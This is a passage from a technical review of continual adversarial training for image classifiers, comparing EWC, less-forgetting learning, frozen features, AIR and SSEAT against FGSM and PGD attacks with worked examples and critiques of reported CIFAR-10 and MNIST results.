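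For example, suppose a network has only two weights, both equal to 1 after training on PGD, with F_1 = 9, F_2 = 1 and λ = 1, and suppose it resists FGSM whenever the weights add up to 3. Plain training treats the weights alike and raises each to 1.5, where the penalty would be ½(9 × 0.5² + 1 × 0.5²) = 1.25. Raising the first weight to 1.1 and the second to 1.9 also gives a total of 3, but with the smallest possible penalty, ½(9 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.9²) = 0.45. EWC therefore mostly changes the weight that PGD resistance depends on less. In real training the total would stop a little short of 3, because EWC minimizes the sum of the penalty and the new loss.

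If both weights mattered equally, with F_1 = F_2 = 5, the lowest penalty would be 1.25, with both weights again at 1.5. EWC helps only when some weights can change without much effect on the earlier task. A penalty that ignores importance restricts those weights as much as the others. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested such a penalty on MNIST digits with scrambled pixels, and the network forgot less of the first task but could not learn the second properly.

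The choice of examples in step 2 also affects robustness. Gradients on unaltered images show which weights matter for clean accuracy, and these may differ from the weights that protect the network from PGD.

### Less-forgetting learning and frozen features

Less-forgetting learning (LFL) penalizes changes in what the network computes and lets the weights themselves move. Jung, Ju and colleagues (2016), in *Less-forgetting Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, treated the last layer of a classifier as the part that draws boundaries between classes and everything below it as a feature extractor, which turns an image into a list of numbers. They keep a copy of the old network, freeze the last layer of the new one so that the boundaries stay put, and train the rest on the new data with this loss:

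$$L = \lambda_c L_c + \lambda_e \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert f_{old}(x) - f_{new}(x) \rVert^2$$

L_c is the ordinary classification loss, f_old(x) and f_new(x) are the features that the two networks compute for the same image x, and the two λ's set the relative weights of the loss terms. Jung and colleagues tested the method on a network that learned MNIST digits and then house numbers from photographs. Ordinary retraining cut its MNIST accuracy from 99.32% to 59.93%. LFL kept MNIST accuracy at 97.37% but lowered accuracy on the house numbers by 4 points.

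The images x all come from the new task, since the method assumes that the old data are unavailable. This is a weakness when the tasks are attacks, because in an FGSM stage the penalty keeps the two networks' features similar on FGSM examples but not on PGD examples, which can lie elsewhere in the perturbation budget. The penalty constrains the network even less in a stage of unaltered images, because two networks can compute the same features for a photograph but very different ones once noise is added. Zhou and Hua's MNIST results are consistent with this explanation. After training on PGD and then unaltered images, LFL kept 33.84% accuracy under PGD, while EWC kept 91.97%.

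Freezing the feature extractor is the simplest of the three methods. After the first task, developers train only the fully connected layers at the end of the network. The features stay fixed, so forgetting can come only from changes to those final layers.

### How the three methods scored

The table gives the final accuracies after training on PGD and then FGSM.

| Method | MNIST, PGD | MNIST, FGSM | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, FGSM |
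|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 2.56% | 96.96% | 17.14% | 60.24% |
| EWC | 94.77% | 96.90% | 24.44% | 45.18% |
| LFL | 25.05% | 98.40% | 24.18% | 46.71% |
| Frozen features | 95.23% | 97.93% | 42.51% | 44.54% |
| Joint training | 94.29% | 96.72% | 42.56% | 49.81% |

EWC prevented forgetting on MNIST but barely reduced it on CIFAR-10, where it kept only 7 points more PGD accuracy than plain training. Zhou and Hua do not explain the difference. The quadratic penalty is accurate only near the old weights, and a harder dataset may leave few weights free to change. A larger λ would protect PGD accuracy better but probably lower FGSM accuracy, which was already below that of joint training.

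Frozen features kept as much PGD accuracy on CIFAR-10 as joint training did. On the new attack, they scored about 5 points below joint training and almost 16 points below plain training. The comparison with joint training is fairer, because the plain network's 60.24% accuracy is suspiciously high. In the three-stage sequence from PGD through FGSM to unaltered images, frozen features did better than joint training on all three tasks.

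Freezing the features fails when training goes from FGSM to PGD. On CIFAR-10, the network with frozen features reached 24.88% accuracy under PGD, compared with 43.30% for LFL and 40.53% for EWC. On MNIST, with features learned from unaltered images, PGD accuracy was 11.35%, which is the share of test images showing the digit 1, so the network had probably failed in the same way as Cai and colleagues' SVHN baseline. In the supplement, Zhou and Hua explain that attacks disturb the early layers as well as the classifier, so retraining the classifier on top of fragile features cannot make the network robust.

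One result for frozen features contradicts this pattern and is hard to believe, because an attack should not make images easier to classify. After training on CIFAR-10 with unaltered images, then FGSM, then PGD, the network scored 37.95% on unaltered images and 53.28% under FGSM.

Freezing therefore suits a developer who can train on the hardest attack first. Someone defending a model already in use cannot choose the order in which attacks appear, and a later attack may be harder than any used to train the features.

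### How much is catastrophic overfitting?

Catastrophic overfitting can leave an FGSM-trained network defenceless against PGD even without an earlier PGD stage. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named this failure in *Fast is better than free*, where they trained CIFAR-10 networks from scratch on FGSM with a budget of 8/255. When every FGSM attack started from the unaltered image, the final network correctly classified 85.18% of clean images but 0.00% of images attacked with PGD. When FGSM started from a random point within the budget and took a slightly larger step, PGD accuracy was 46.06%.

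In one of Andriushchenko and Flammarion's runs, PGD accuracy fell from 40.1% to 0.0% around the 23rd pass through the data, while FGSM accuracy rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. A ResNet-50 in *Exploiting Frequency Spectrum of Adversarial Images for General Robustness* (2023) scored 97.1% under FGSM and 1.5% under PGD. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the random start prevented this collapse up to a budget of about 9/255 but failed at 10/255. *SORA* (2026) still includes plain FGSM training as a baseline that has this problem.

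*Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022) traced how the loss surface becomes too jagged for FGSM to find adversarial examples. The researchers added an easy-to-learn, label-dependent pattern to CIFAR-10 images and trained networks on the modified images. Under both FGSM and PGD training, the loss surface became more curved as the network learned to combine the pattern with the harder features of the photographs. PGD training then limited the curvature, but FGSM training did not, and its final curvature was 100 times as high. By then the FGSM perturbations pointed in meaningless directions, so the network could classify the examples without robust features and went back to relying on the easy pattern, as it would in ordinary training.

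An FGSM stage that collapses is therefore similar to ordinary training on slightly noisy images. A network that was robust to PGD before such a stage will lose that robustness, and the loss will appear as forgetting in the accuracy table.

In several of Zhou and Hua's results, inflated FGSM accuracy accompanied a loss of PGD accuracy. After training on PGD and then FGSM on CIFAR-10, FGSM accuracy was 60.24%, well above the 49.81% from joint training, while PGD accuracy had fallen to 17.14%. On MNIST, FGSM accuracy was 96.96% and PGD accuracy was 2.56%. On CIFAR-100, PGD accuracy hardly fell and FGSM accuracy was not inflated.

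Zhou and Hua report AutoAttack results only in the supplement, because researchers use AutoAttack to evaluate models and not to train them. A CIFAR-10 network trained only on PGD scored 34.71% under AutoAttack, but 0.17% after further training on FGSM. It still scored 17.14% under PGD, evidently because PGD was too weak a test to reveal the loss of robustness.

A second stage of unaltered images did the same damage, with 15.19% left under PGD and 0.08% under AutoAttack. This does not rule out catastrophic overfitting in the FGSM stage, because training on unaltered images does nothing to preserve robustness, whereas FGSM training does when it works. Wong and colleagues' random-start networks reached about 45% under PGD without training on it. If Zhou and Hua's FGSM stage had worked as well, the network should have ended far above zero even if it had forgotten everything from the PGD stage.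 Catastrophic overfitting could thus account for nearly all of the loss on CIFAR-10.

The evidence is indirect. Zhou and Hua report scores only at the end of each stage, not after each pass through the data, which would show whether the drop was sudden. They also trained a network on unaltered images and then on FGSM, but they don't give its PGD score, which would show what the FGSM stage does without a PGD stage before it. That network's FGSM accuracy was an ordinary 49.30%, with no sign of a collapse, so the same FGSM training may have had different effects depending on the starting point.

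Starting from a robust model can even prevent the collapse, so later FGSM training need not destroy resistance to PGD. Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, took transformers that other researchers had made robust on ImageNet and trained them further on smaller datasets. At 8/255, training all the weights on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM gave a best PGD accuracy of 57.60%, compared with 60.08% for training with PGD. The transformers overfitted only from 12/255 upwards, whereas a ResNet-50 trained from scratch at 8/255 ended with almost no resistance to PGD. On photographs of dogs and of flowers, the average AutoAttack accuracy of the FGSM-trained models was within half a percentage point of that of the PGD-trained ones. The transformers differed from Zhou and Hua's network and had far more pretraining, so these results don't show that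 Zhou and Hua's network avoided a collapse.

Catastrophic overfitting may also help explain why freezing worked so well. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting*, found that the collapse starts in the early layers and distorts them most. When they removed the largest 10% of the weights in the first five layers of a collapsed network, its FGSM accuracy fell by 22 points and its PGD accuracy rose to 2.65%. Doing the same to the last layers had much less effect. They concluded that the network had built shortcuts in its early layers that defeat only one-step attacks. A network with frozen features cannot build such shortcuts. In Zhao and Bagchi's tests, training only the last layer with FGSM stayed stable even at 32/255. Zhou and Hua's frozen CIFAR-10 network scored 42.51% under PGD and 44.54% under FGSM, a normal gap between the two attacks. Freezing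 may have helped as much by preventing catastrophic overfitting in the second stage as by preventing forgetting.

If so, a developer might avoid most of the loss by starting FGSM from a random point, without any continual learning method. Zhou and Hua describe only classic FGSM and do not test this.

Zhou and Hua's supplement contains a better test of forgetting, in which both stages use PGD and only the norm of the budget changes. After training under an ℓ∞ budget and then an ℓ2 budget, their CIFAR-10 network scored 21.88% on the ℓ∞ attack, against 44.84% for joint training. In the reverse order, it scored 64.41% on the ℓ2 attack, against 78.39% for joint training. Because PGD takes multiple steps, this test avoids the usual cause of catastrophic overfitting, which is training on a one-step attack. The joint scores also show that one network can resist both attacks. Zhou and Hua report no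 results for EWC, LFL or frozen features on this pair of attacks.

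## AIR, 2024: replay without stored examples

Freezing the features worked only when the hardest attack came first, and EWC and LFL barely reduced forgetting on CIFAR-10. Zhou and Hua designed Anisotropic and Isotropic Replay (AIR) for attacks that arrive in any order and for a defender who is not allowed to keep old data. The method in *Sustainable Self-evolution Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) stores old adversarial examples, which privacy rules could forbid. AIR instead makes substitutes from the examples of the current attack, a form of the pseudo-replay that Anthony Robins described in 1995.

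### Matching the previous model's outputs

AIR keeps a frozen copy of the network from the previous stage. While the new network trains on the new attack, both networks classify the same substitute images, and an extra loss term penalizes any difference between their answers. The technique is called self-distillation, because the network learns from an earlier version of itself. The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

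$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

Here p and q are the probabilities that the two networks give each class k. If the old network gives 70% cat and 30% dog and the new one gives 90% cat and 10% dog, the divergence is about 0.15. It is zero only when the two networks give identical probabilities.

The substitutes can replace old data because all the adversarial examples made from an image lie close to that image. If the two networks agree throughout the region around it, the new network should classify PGD examples much as the old one did, even if it no longer trains on them. LFL also compares the old and new networks on current data, but only at the new attack's examples, while AIR compares them over a wider area.

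Zhou and Hua give two reasons for altering the new examples beforehand. First, the old network has not learned the new attack, so it may label an attacked cat as a dog. Adversarial training uses the label "cat" for the same image, so the two loss terms would then conflict. Second, the unaltered examples are still adversarial, which makes them hard to fit without forgetting.

### Noise and blends

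The isotropic substitute is a current adversarial example x with random noise and a random transformation:

$$x_{IR} = T(x + \sigma r)$$

The noise r comes from a Gaussian distribution, σ sets its strength, and T rotates, crops, flips or partly erases the image at random. These changes disrupt the precise pattern the attack relied on, but a picture of a cat still shows a cat. The loss term L_IR is the KL divergence between the two networks' outputs on x_IR.

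The anisotropic substitute blends two adversarial examples from the same batch, pixel by pixel:

$$x_{AR} = \alpha x_1 + (1-\alpha)\, x_2, \qquad \alpha \sim U[0.3,\, 0.7]$$

The weight α is random but never far from one half, so both pictures remain visible in the blend. Zhou and Hua wanted the blends to fill the gaps between training examples and prepare the network for unfamiliar inputs that later attacks might produce.

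A blend of two images has no obvious correct label. Mixup, which AIR borrows, averages the two images' labels with the same weights as their pixels. Zhou and Hua tried averaging the old network's outputs instead of labels, but training sometimes collapsed. They attributed this to errors in those outputs, which accumulate when two inaccurate outputs are averaged. The network is also nonlinear, so its output for a blend is not the average of its outputs for the two images.

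Suppose the old network labels an attacked cat 90% dog and an attacked truck 90% truck (invented figures). Averaging these outputs gives a target of about 45% dog and 45% truck for an equal blend of the two images. But the old network might output 70% truck and 20% cat for the blend itself. The averaged target would then penalize even an exact copy of the old network, even though the term is meant to keep the new network close to the old one. AIR's term, L_AR, therefore uses the old network's output on the blend as the target, so an exact copy has zero loss.

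### The consistency term and the full loss

A further term concerns only the new network. It penalizes differences between the network's answers to an adversarial example x and to its isotropic version x_IR:

$$L_{reg} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p^{1}(x)\,\|\,p^{1}(x_{IR})\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p^{2}(x)\,\|\,p^{2}(x_{IR})\big)\right]$$

The superscripts refer to two passes through the network, each with dropout, which randomly switches off some units. Training the network to produce consistent outputs whichever units are off discourages it from relying on a few specific features.

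Self-distillation trains the new network to match the old one on altered images, and adversarial training trains it to predict the correct labels on unaltered attacks. The consistency term links the altered images to the unaltered attacks. Zhou and Hua compare its effect to that of TRADES, a 2019 defence that penalizes differences between a network's outputs on clean and adversarial images.

The full loss is:

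$$L_{AIR} = L_{AT} + \lambda_{SD}(L_{IR} + L_{AR}) + \lambda_{reg} L_{reg}$$

L_AT is the ordinary adversarial training loss on the new attack, and the two λ's set the weights of the old network's outputs and the consistency term. AIR stores one old network and no images, but each training step needs extra passes through the old and new networks.

### Scores on CIFAR-10

The table compares AIR with plain adversarial training, frozen features and joint training in Zhou and Hua's experiments. All scores are from the end of the training sequence.

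| Training sequence | Tested on | Plain | Frozen features | AIR | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, FGSM | PGD | 17.14% | 42.51% | 43.00% | 42.56% |
| | FGSM | 60.24% | 44.54% | 52.26% | 49.81% |
| PGD, FGSM, unaltered | PGD | 21.87% | 44.42% | 42.35% | 44.36% |
| | FGSM | 36.80% | 53.63% | 52.44% | 51.35% |
| | Unaltered | 84.59% | 73.77% | 76.66% | 70.62% |
| Unaltered, FGSM, PGD | Unaltered | 70.93% | 37.95% | 75.75% | 70.62% |
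| | FGSM | 40.70% | 53.28% | 53.51% | 51.35% |
| | PGD | 44.04% | 40.62% | 43.12% | 44.36% |

When training went from PGD to FGSM, AIR kept about 26 points more PGD accuracy than plain training. Freezing the features did almost as well on PGD, and it slightly beat AIR on both attacks in the longer sequence that starts with PGD. But AIR also worked when training went from FGSM to PGD, where freezing had failed, and reached 44.12% accuracy under PGD.

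The results on CIFAR-100 are weaker. After training on PGD and then FGSM, AIR scored 23.40% under PGD, 2 points above joint training, but 27.51% under FGSM, almost 8 points below it.

AIR's CIFAR-10 result may come partly from preventing catastrophic overfitting in the FGSM stage. Its FGSM accuracy shows no sign of the inflation seen with plain training, and the consistency term discourages the jagged outputs that accompany such overfitting. Zhou and Hua suggest that AIR makes the network's outputs smoother than ordinary adversarial training does.

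The experiment with two PGD budgets is better evidence that AIR reduces forgetting, because neither stage uses a one-step attack. After training on the strong attack and then the weak one, AIR kept 29.09% accuracy under the strong attack. This closes about 70% of the accuracy gap between plain and joint training, though the doubts about the stated budgets apply here too.

All these scores come from FGSM or PGD, which overstated the robustness of the plainly trained network, so AIR's 43.00% could also be too high.

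### What each part contributes, and what it costs

Zhou and Hua ran an ablation of AIR's components on CIFAR-10 in the hard-to-easy order. The isotropic and anisotropic terms each raised accuracy on the earlier attack, PGD, and the consistency term raised accuracy on both attacks. They chose this order because forgetting is worst there and differences are easiest to see, so the ablation doesn't show that every component is needed in the easy-to-hard order.

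AIR's protection against forgetting reduced accuracy on the newest task. FGSM accuracy was 8 points lower than with plain training, and clean accuracy was also 8 points lower in the three-stage sequence ending with unaltered images. Zhou and Hua consider this a small loss for a large gain. The true FGSM loss may be smaller, since the plain network's 60.24% was probably inflated. The gap nearly disappeared when PGD came last. After training on unaltered images and then PGD, AIR scored 45.14% under PGD and plain training scored 45.52%.

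AIR's performance can also fluctuate during training, and Zhou and Hua advise monitoring it to select a better version of the network. A defender without old data could monitor accuracy on the new attack but not on the earlier attacks, where the choice of version matters most for forgetting.

### Why AIR can exceed joint training

After training on PGD and then FGSM, AIR scored higher than joint training on both attacks, so joint training is a reference rather than an upper limit. AIR's lead on PGD is 0.44 points, or 44 of the 10,000 test images, and could be chance. Its 2.45-point lead on FGSM is less likely to be chance, and it leads by more in other results, such as by 5 points on unaltered images in the easy-to-hard sequence.

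Zhou and Hua's explanation is that training on earlier attacks serves as pretraining for later ones, a stage that joint training lacks. They think the benefit is greater when training goes from easy to difficult, because features learned on simpler tasks may generalize better.

AIR differs from joint training in more than the order of training. AIR adds noise, blended images and a consistency penalty, any of which might make a network more robust even if it trained on all the attacks at once. Joint training with the same additions would be a fairer comparison, and it might outperform AIR.

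### Do separate clusters cause forgetting?

Zhou and Hua also tried to explain the forgetting. They plotted the features that a plainly trained network computes for CIFAR-10 images under different attacks. Dog images attacked with FGSM formed one cluster, and dog images attacked with PGD formed another. In their view, the network learns a new cluster for each new attack and loses the old one in the process. In the network trained with AIR, images of the same class formed a single cluster under all the attacks, so learning a new attack would reinforce what the network already knew about the class.

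The plots use t-SNE, a method that maps points from a space with hundreds of dimensions onto a flat plot. It estimates how likely any two points are to be close neighbours in the original space, then tries to keep those neighbours together on the plot. A t-SNE plot can suggest which images the network represents similarly. The distances between clusters and the spread of each cluster are unreliable, because t-SNE adjusts its scale to the local density of points. The plot also changes with the settings and the random starting positions, and some settings produce apparent clusters in pure noise.

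Even if the clusters are real, they needn't cause forgetting. A network can separate the features of two groups of dog images and still classify both as dogs, if both fall on the correct side of the class boundary. Forgetting could also cause the clusters. A successful PGD attack moves the features of a dog image towards another class, so a network that has lost its resistance to PGD would show separate clusters.

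Researchers could test the explanation by measuring the distances between clusters in the original feature space throughout training and checking whether the clusters separate before accuracy falls. They could also penalize the separation directly. AIR's consistency term doesn't quite do this, because it compares the network's outputs, so the features can still differ. The ablation shows that the term helps, but it doesn't show that merging clusters is the reason.

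### Short sequences and similar attacks

Krukowski, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025) objected in *SHIELD* that Zhou and Hua had tested AIR on only two or three tasks in a row. Small errors could build up over a longer sequence, because each new network copies the previous one, including the effects of any forgetting.

Krukowski and colleagues also compared AIR's published CIFAR-100 scores with those of SHIELD, which generates separate weights for each task and trains without adversarial examples. After three stages (unaltered images, FGSM and PGD), SHIELD scored 27.82% under PGD and AIR scored 23.04%. SHIELD was also 1 point better under FGSM and 1 point worse on unaltered images. But their experiments provided the task's identity at test time, which a real defender would seldom have. The comparison also doesn't show how AIR performs over more than three stages.

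The similarity of the attacks is a more serious limit. FGSM and PGD change pixels within the same budget, so noisy FGSM examples may lie near PGD examples, but slightly bent or recoloured images may lie well outside the area the substitutes cover. Wang, Wang and Qian (2025), in *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training*, warned that AIR may fail for this reason when attacks differ greatly. The objection is plausible, but they did not include AIR in their main comparisons and have not measured the failure.

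*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) provides indirect evidence about AIR. It reports that penalizing changes in a network's outputs under random noise helped during initial training, but that preserving robustness during later training on new attacks required a penalty based on adversarial changes. The noise penalty compares a network with itself, as AIR's consistency term does. Unlike AIR, however, it does not use the old network's answers, so the result does not rule out that AIR would work on the same attacks.

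A defender who can keep a summary of old data can instead replay artificial features drawn from a mixture of Gaussian distributions, as *Supplementary Materials for “Robustness Under Data Scarcity”* (2026) describes. These resembled the features of real adversarial examples more closely than samples from a single Gaussian did. They carry information about the earlier attacks themselves, whereas AIR has to recover it from the old network's outputs on altered versions of the new attack.

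## SSEAT, 2024: replay of stored adversarial examples

AIR makes substitutes for old adversarial examples because its defender is not allowed to keep any data. Sustainable Self-evolution Adversarial Training (SSEAT), by Wang and colleagues, lets the defender keep a small amount. The network trains first on unaltered images and then on one attack per stage. A buffer carries 1,000 examples from earlier stages into each new stage, and a penalty keeps the new network's predictions close to the old network's.

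### Choosing which examples to keep

After each stage, SSEAT pools the buffer with the examples from the latest attack and selects 1,000 for the next stage. Wang and colleagues want both typical examples, which lie near the centre of their class in the network's feature space, and examples close to the boundary with another class. Calculating these positions directly takes a lot of computation, so they estimate them from how consistently the network classifies altered copies of the same image.

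The network classifies T copies of an image x, altered by changing the colours, skewing the picture or blanking out part of it. Q_c is the number of copies that it assigns to class c. The uncertainty score is:

$$r(x) = 1 - \frac{1}{T}\max_c Q_c$$

Suppose the network sees ten copies of an attacked picture of a truck and labels seven of them "truck", two "car" and one "ship". The largest count is 7, so r = 1 − 7/10 = 0.3. If it labeled all ten "truck", r would be 0 and SSEAT would treat the image as typical. A split of four, three and three would give r = 0.6, which suggests the image is near a boundary.

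SSEAT then sorts the candidates from certain to uncertain and takes them at even intervals. With 2,000 candidates for 1,000 places, it keeps every second one.

The score measures how consistently the network labels the copies, whether or not the labels are correct. If the network labelled all ten copies of the truck "ship", r would also be 0, and a completely successful attack would count as a typical example. Wang and colleagues describe Q_c as the count for the true class, which would avoid this problem, but their formula uses the count for the most frequent class.

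At this buffer size, the rule probably does little better than random selection. Taking every second example from a sorted list gives almost the same spread of uncertainty as taking a random half. Ten copies also allow only ten possible scores, so many candidates tie and their order is arbitrary. The rule could matter more if the buffer were much smaller than the pool, but Wang and colleagues did not compare it with random selection. Mi and colleagues study networks that learn new classes under a fixed attack. They store robust and representative examples to counter the gradient masking they found when too little old data was available.

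Repeated selection also shrinks the share of the oldest examples. If each stage adds 1,000 examples and uncertainty is similar across stages, every selection discards about half of what the buffer held before. During the fifth attack, the buffer would hold about 500 examples of the fourth attack, 250 of the third, 125 of the second, and 62 or 63 each of the first attack and the unaltered images. With equal shares, it would hold 200 of each.

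### Staying close to the old network

The penalty uses the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence in AIR. It compares two sets of class probabilities, p and q, with their average m:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p \,\|\, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)$$

If the old network gives 70% cat and 30% dog and the new one gives 90% cat and 10% dog, the average is 80% cat and 20% dog, and the JS divergence is about 0.03. The JS divergence is at most ln 2, or about 0.69, whereas the KL divergence has no upper limit, so a single image on which the two predictions differ completely can dominate the loss.

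The two networks receive differently altered versions of the same image, so the penalty also encourages predictions that do not depend on the alteration. Before comparing the outputs, SSEAT divides the logits by a temperature τ. A temperature below 1 sharpens the probabilities, so τ = 0.5 turns 70% and 30% into about 84% and 16%. Wang and colleagues recommend a low temperature because adversarially trained networks tend to predict with low confidence.

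In the full method, the penalty applies only to examples from the buffer. An old network may misclassify examples of an attack it has never trained on, which is a problem AIR has to work around. SSEAT avoids this problem because the buffer contains only examples from the old network's own training, where its predictions should be more reliable.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10. For each attack, they made 1,000 training images, 100 per class, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. All tests were black-box. One sequence contained FGSM, PGD and three related attacks, SIM, DIM and VNIM, designed to make examples against one network that also fool others. The table gives the accuracies after the last stage.

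| Training | FGSM | PGD | SIM | DIM | VNIM | Unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 71.61% | 78.04% | 60.56% | 70.38% | 69.46% | 83.01% |
| Sequence without remedies | 68.21% | 72.49% | 73.12% | 71.18% | 73.35% | 60.52% |
| SSEAT | 74.86% | 78.35% | 76.79% | 74.10% | 77.92% | 81.92% |

SSEAT raised accuracy by 3 to 7 points on the attacks and by 21 points on unaltered images. On CIFAR-100, the gains were 3 to 6 points on five attacks and 16 points on unaltered images. SSEAT also raised accuracy on unaltered images from 61.45% to 83.14% in a second CIFAR-10 sequence, which included ZOO, an attack that estimates gradients from a network's outputs.

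The network had therefore mainly forgotten how to classify unaltered images, which it had learned in its first stage. Wang and colleagues report only final scores, so readers cannot calculate forgetting for each attack, but it was probably small. On five attacks absent from training, the network trained in sequence without remedies scored between 69.64% and 72.46%, about the same as on the attacks it had trained on. A network that forgot everything specific to FGSM would probably still score around 70% on it. All these attacks add ℓ∞ noise within the same budget, and learning to resist one evidently gives robustness to most of the others.

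SSEAT's clearest advantage over standard adversarial training was 16 points on SIM. It led by 0.31 points on PGD, about three of the 1,000 test images, and was a point behind on unaltered images. Wang and colleagues did not include joint training on all five attacks, so their results don't show how much of the remaining error comes from training in sequence.

### The buffer and the penalty separately

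Wang and colleagues tested the two remedies separately and together on CIFAR-10. With only the penalty, the network averaged 72.8% accuracy over five attacks and scored 80.22% on unaltered images. With only the buffer, it averaged 74.7% and scored 81.97%. With both, it averaged 76.4% and scored 82.92%.

Either remedy alone brought accuracy on unaltered images above 80%, compared with about 61% for the unprotected sequences in the other CIFAR-10 experiments. The buffer was slightly better on unaltered images and about 2 points better on attacks. If the estimate of its contents is right, a few dozen unaltered images preserved much of the accuracy on unaltered images in the last stage, which fits the general finding that retaining something takes less data than learning it.

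Without a buffer, the penalty has to compare the networks on the current attack's examples. In the full method, it compares them on old examples. Adding this version of the penalty to the buffer raised accuracy by less than 2 points on attacks and about 1 point on unaltered images.

### Mixing original data into adversarial text training

*Learning What to Fail On* (2026) varies the amount of original data in a different setting, natural language inference, where a network decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In each round, a language model writes new sentences, and the method keeps a sentence if the network misclassifies it and three other language models give it the intended label. The network then retrains on a selection of these failures, with or without original training data.

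On SNLI, a standard inference test, accuracy was 88.48% before retraining, 90.54% after retraining on failures alone and 92.60% with the best mixture of failures and original data. On a harder set that people had written to fool such models, the scores were 75.04%, 79.12% and 80.95%. Adding original data helped by about 2 points on both tests, but accuracy rose even without it, so the experiment found no forgetting of the original task that the mixture could have prevented.

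The best ratio of original to adversarial examples is uncertain. The paper defines it as one to four, but elsewhere gives it as four to one. Four to one fits the results better, because accuracy would then rise steadily as the share of original data grows.

The experiment also does not test whether the network retains its robustness, because the researchers never retested it on the failures from earlier rounds. Even their measure of forgetting, which influences which failures the method selects, uses only accuracy on ordinary validation data.

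### Stored and regenerated examples

A stored adversarial example exploits the weaknesses of the network it was made for. Once training changes the weights, the example may no longer fool the network, even though a new attack might.

A classifier with two input features shows the difference. Suppose it calculates the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and is correct when the score is positive. The input is (0.6, 0.2) and both weights are 1, so the score is 0.8. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 lowers both features by 0.5, which gives (0.1, −0.3) and a score of −0.2, so the attack succeeds. The developer stores this example, and later training changes the weights to 2 and −1.

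The new classifier is easier to fool than the old one, even though it now classifies the stored example correctly, with a score of 2 × 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.5. An attacker who reruns the attack will lower the first feature and raise the second, which gives (0.1, 0.7) and a score of 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.5. The new classifier resists only budgets below about 0.33, down from 0.4 for the old one.

A network that trains on fixed images can learn to handle their particular noise while remaining vulnerable to attacks in other directions. If the test images are also fixed, the score will not reflect this weakness. Cai and colleagues' batch mixing and the replay experiments in Dai and colleagues' 2025 work on continual robust training avoid the training problem by rerunning old attacks against the current network.

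Stored examples are a reasonable choice for training. A defender who has caught adversarial images from a real attacker can replay them even without the program that made them, and replaying an image requires no attack steps. Evaluators should still attack the updated network to test its robustness.

Wang and colleagues instead prepared a set of images for each attack, and they do not name the network that the attacks targeted. Their formulas include an inner maximization, which would add fresh noise to each image during training, but their description of the experiments mentions only prepared sets. Even if they did add this noise, adding it to a stored SIM example would not be the same as running SIM again.

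The test seems to have been easy, since standard adversarial training reached 78.04% under PGD, whereas Mądry and colleagues' network scored 64% against black-box attacks.

The network trained without remedies also did better on attacked images than on unaltered ones, by 8 to 13 points. SSEAT did too when Wang and colleagues gave it more adversarial training data. With the smallest amount, its accuracy was between 70% and 76% on five attacks and 81.50% on unaltered images. With ten times as much data per stage, it was about 92% on all five attacks and 78.80% on unaltered images. The noise probably made the images easier to classify, perhaps by revealing the label, as it may have done with Cai and colleagues' house numbers.

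### Four times the budget, almost the same accuracy

Wang and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with larger budgets. The table gives SSEAT's accuracy.

| Budget | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 50 steps | SIM | DIM | Unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 74.9% | 78.4% | 76.1% | 75.6% | 72.3% | 83.1% |
| 16/255 | 73.8% | 77.2% | 74.0% | 73.8% | 71.3% | 81.6% |
| 32/255 | 72.3% | 76.7% | 72.5% | 72.1% | 70.6% | 81.2% |

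A budget of 32/255 lets an attacker change every colour value by up to an eighth of its range. Yet accuracy under 20-step PGD fell by only 1.7 points, about the same drop as on unaltered images. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's PGD-trained network had 30.65% accuracy at 16/255 when attacked directly.

Standard adversarial training was as stable as SSEAT in this test, with accuracy falling from 78.0% to 75.5% under 20-step PGD. SSEAT's buffer or penalty therefore cannot explain its small decline, which Wang and colleagues took as evidence that it generalizes well. The stability more likely comes from using images that were not aimed at the network under test. Stronger noise makes such images look worse but does not reliably push them towards the wrong class. Accuracy on unaltered images also changes with the noise budget, which suggests that the researchers trained a new network for each budget.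 Each network would then have seen noise of the same strength in training as in testing.

### SSEAT in later comparisons

SSEAT has since become a baseline for related methods. In *Robustness Under Data Scarcity*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied defenders who have only a few examples of each attack. With ten examples per class on CIFAR-10, SSEAT's accuracy was 60% to 66% on five attacks and 70.36% on unaltered images, according to *Supplementary Materials for “Robustness Under Data Scarcity”*. Their own method, which replays artificial features instead of stored images, scored 68% to 75% on the attacks and 78.06% on unaltered images.

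These CIFAR-10 scores have a similar problem. SSEAT scored 64.87% under AutoAttack but 60.03% under FGSM, although AutoAttack is far stronger when it targets the network under test. On ImageNet-1K, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the AutoAttack score was lower, as expected, with 25.94% against 36.28% under FGSM in one sequence.

Another ImageNet-1K test varied the PGD budget. According to the labels, SSEAT's accuracy under 20-step PGD was 21.76% at 8/255 and 45.88% at 16/255, and every other method also did better at the larger budget. The labels are probably swapped. If so, doubling the budget cut SSEAT's accuracy by more than half, which contrasts sharply with the 2024 CIFAR-10 results.

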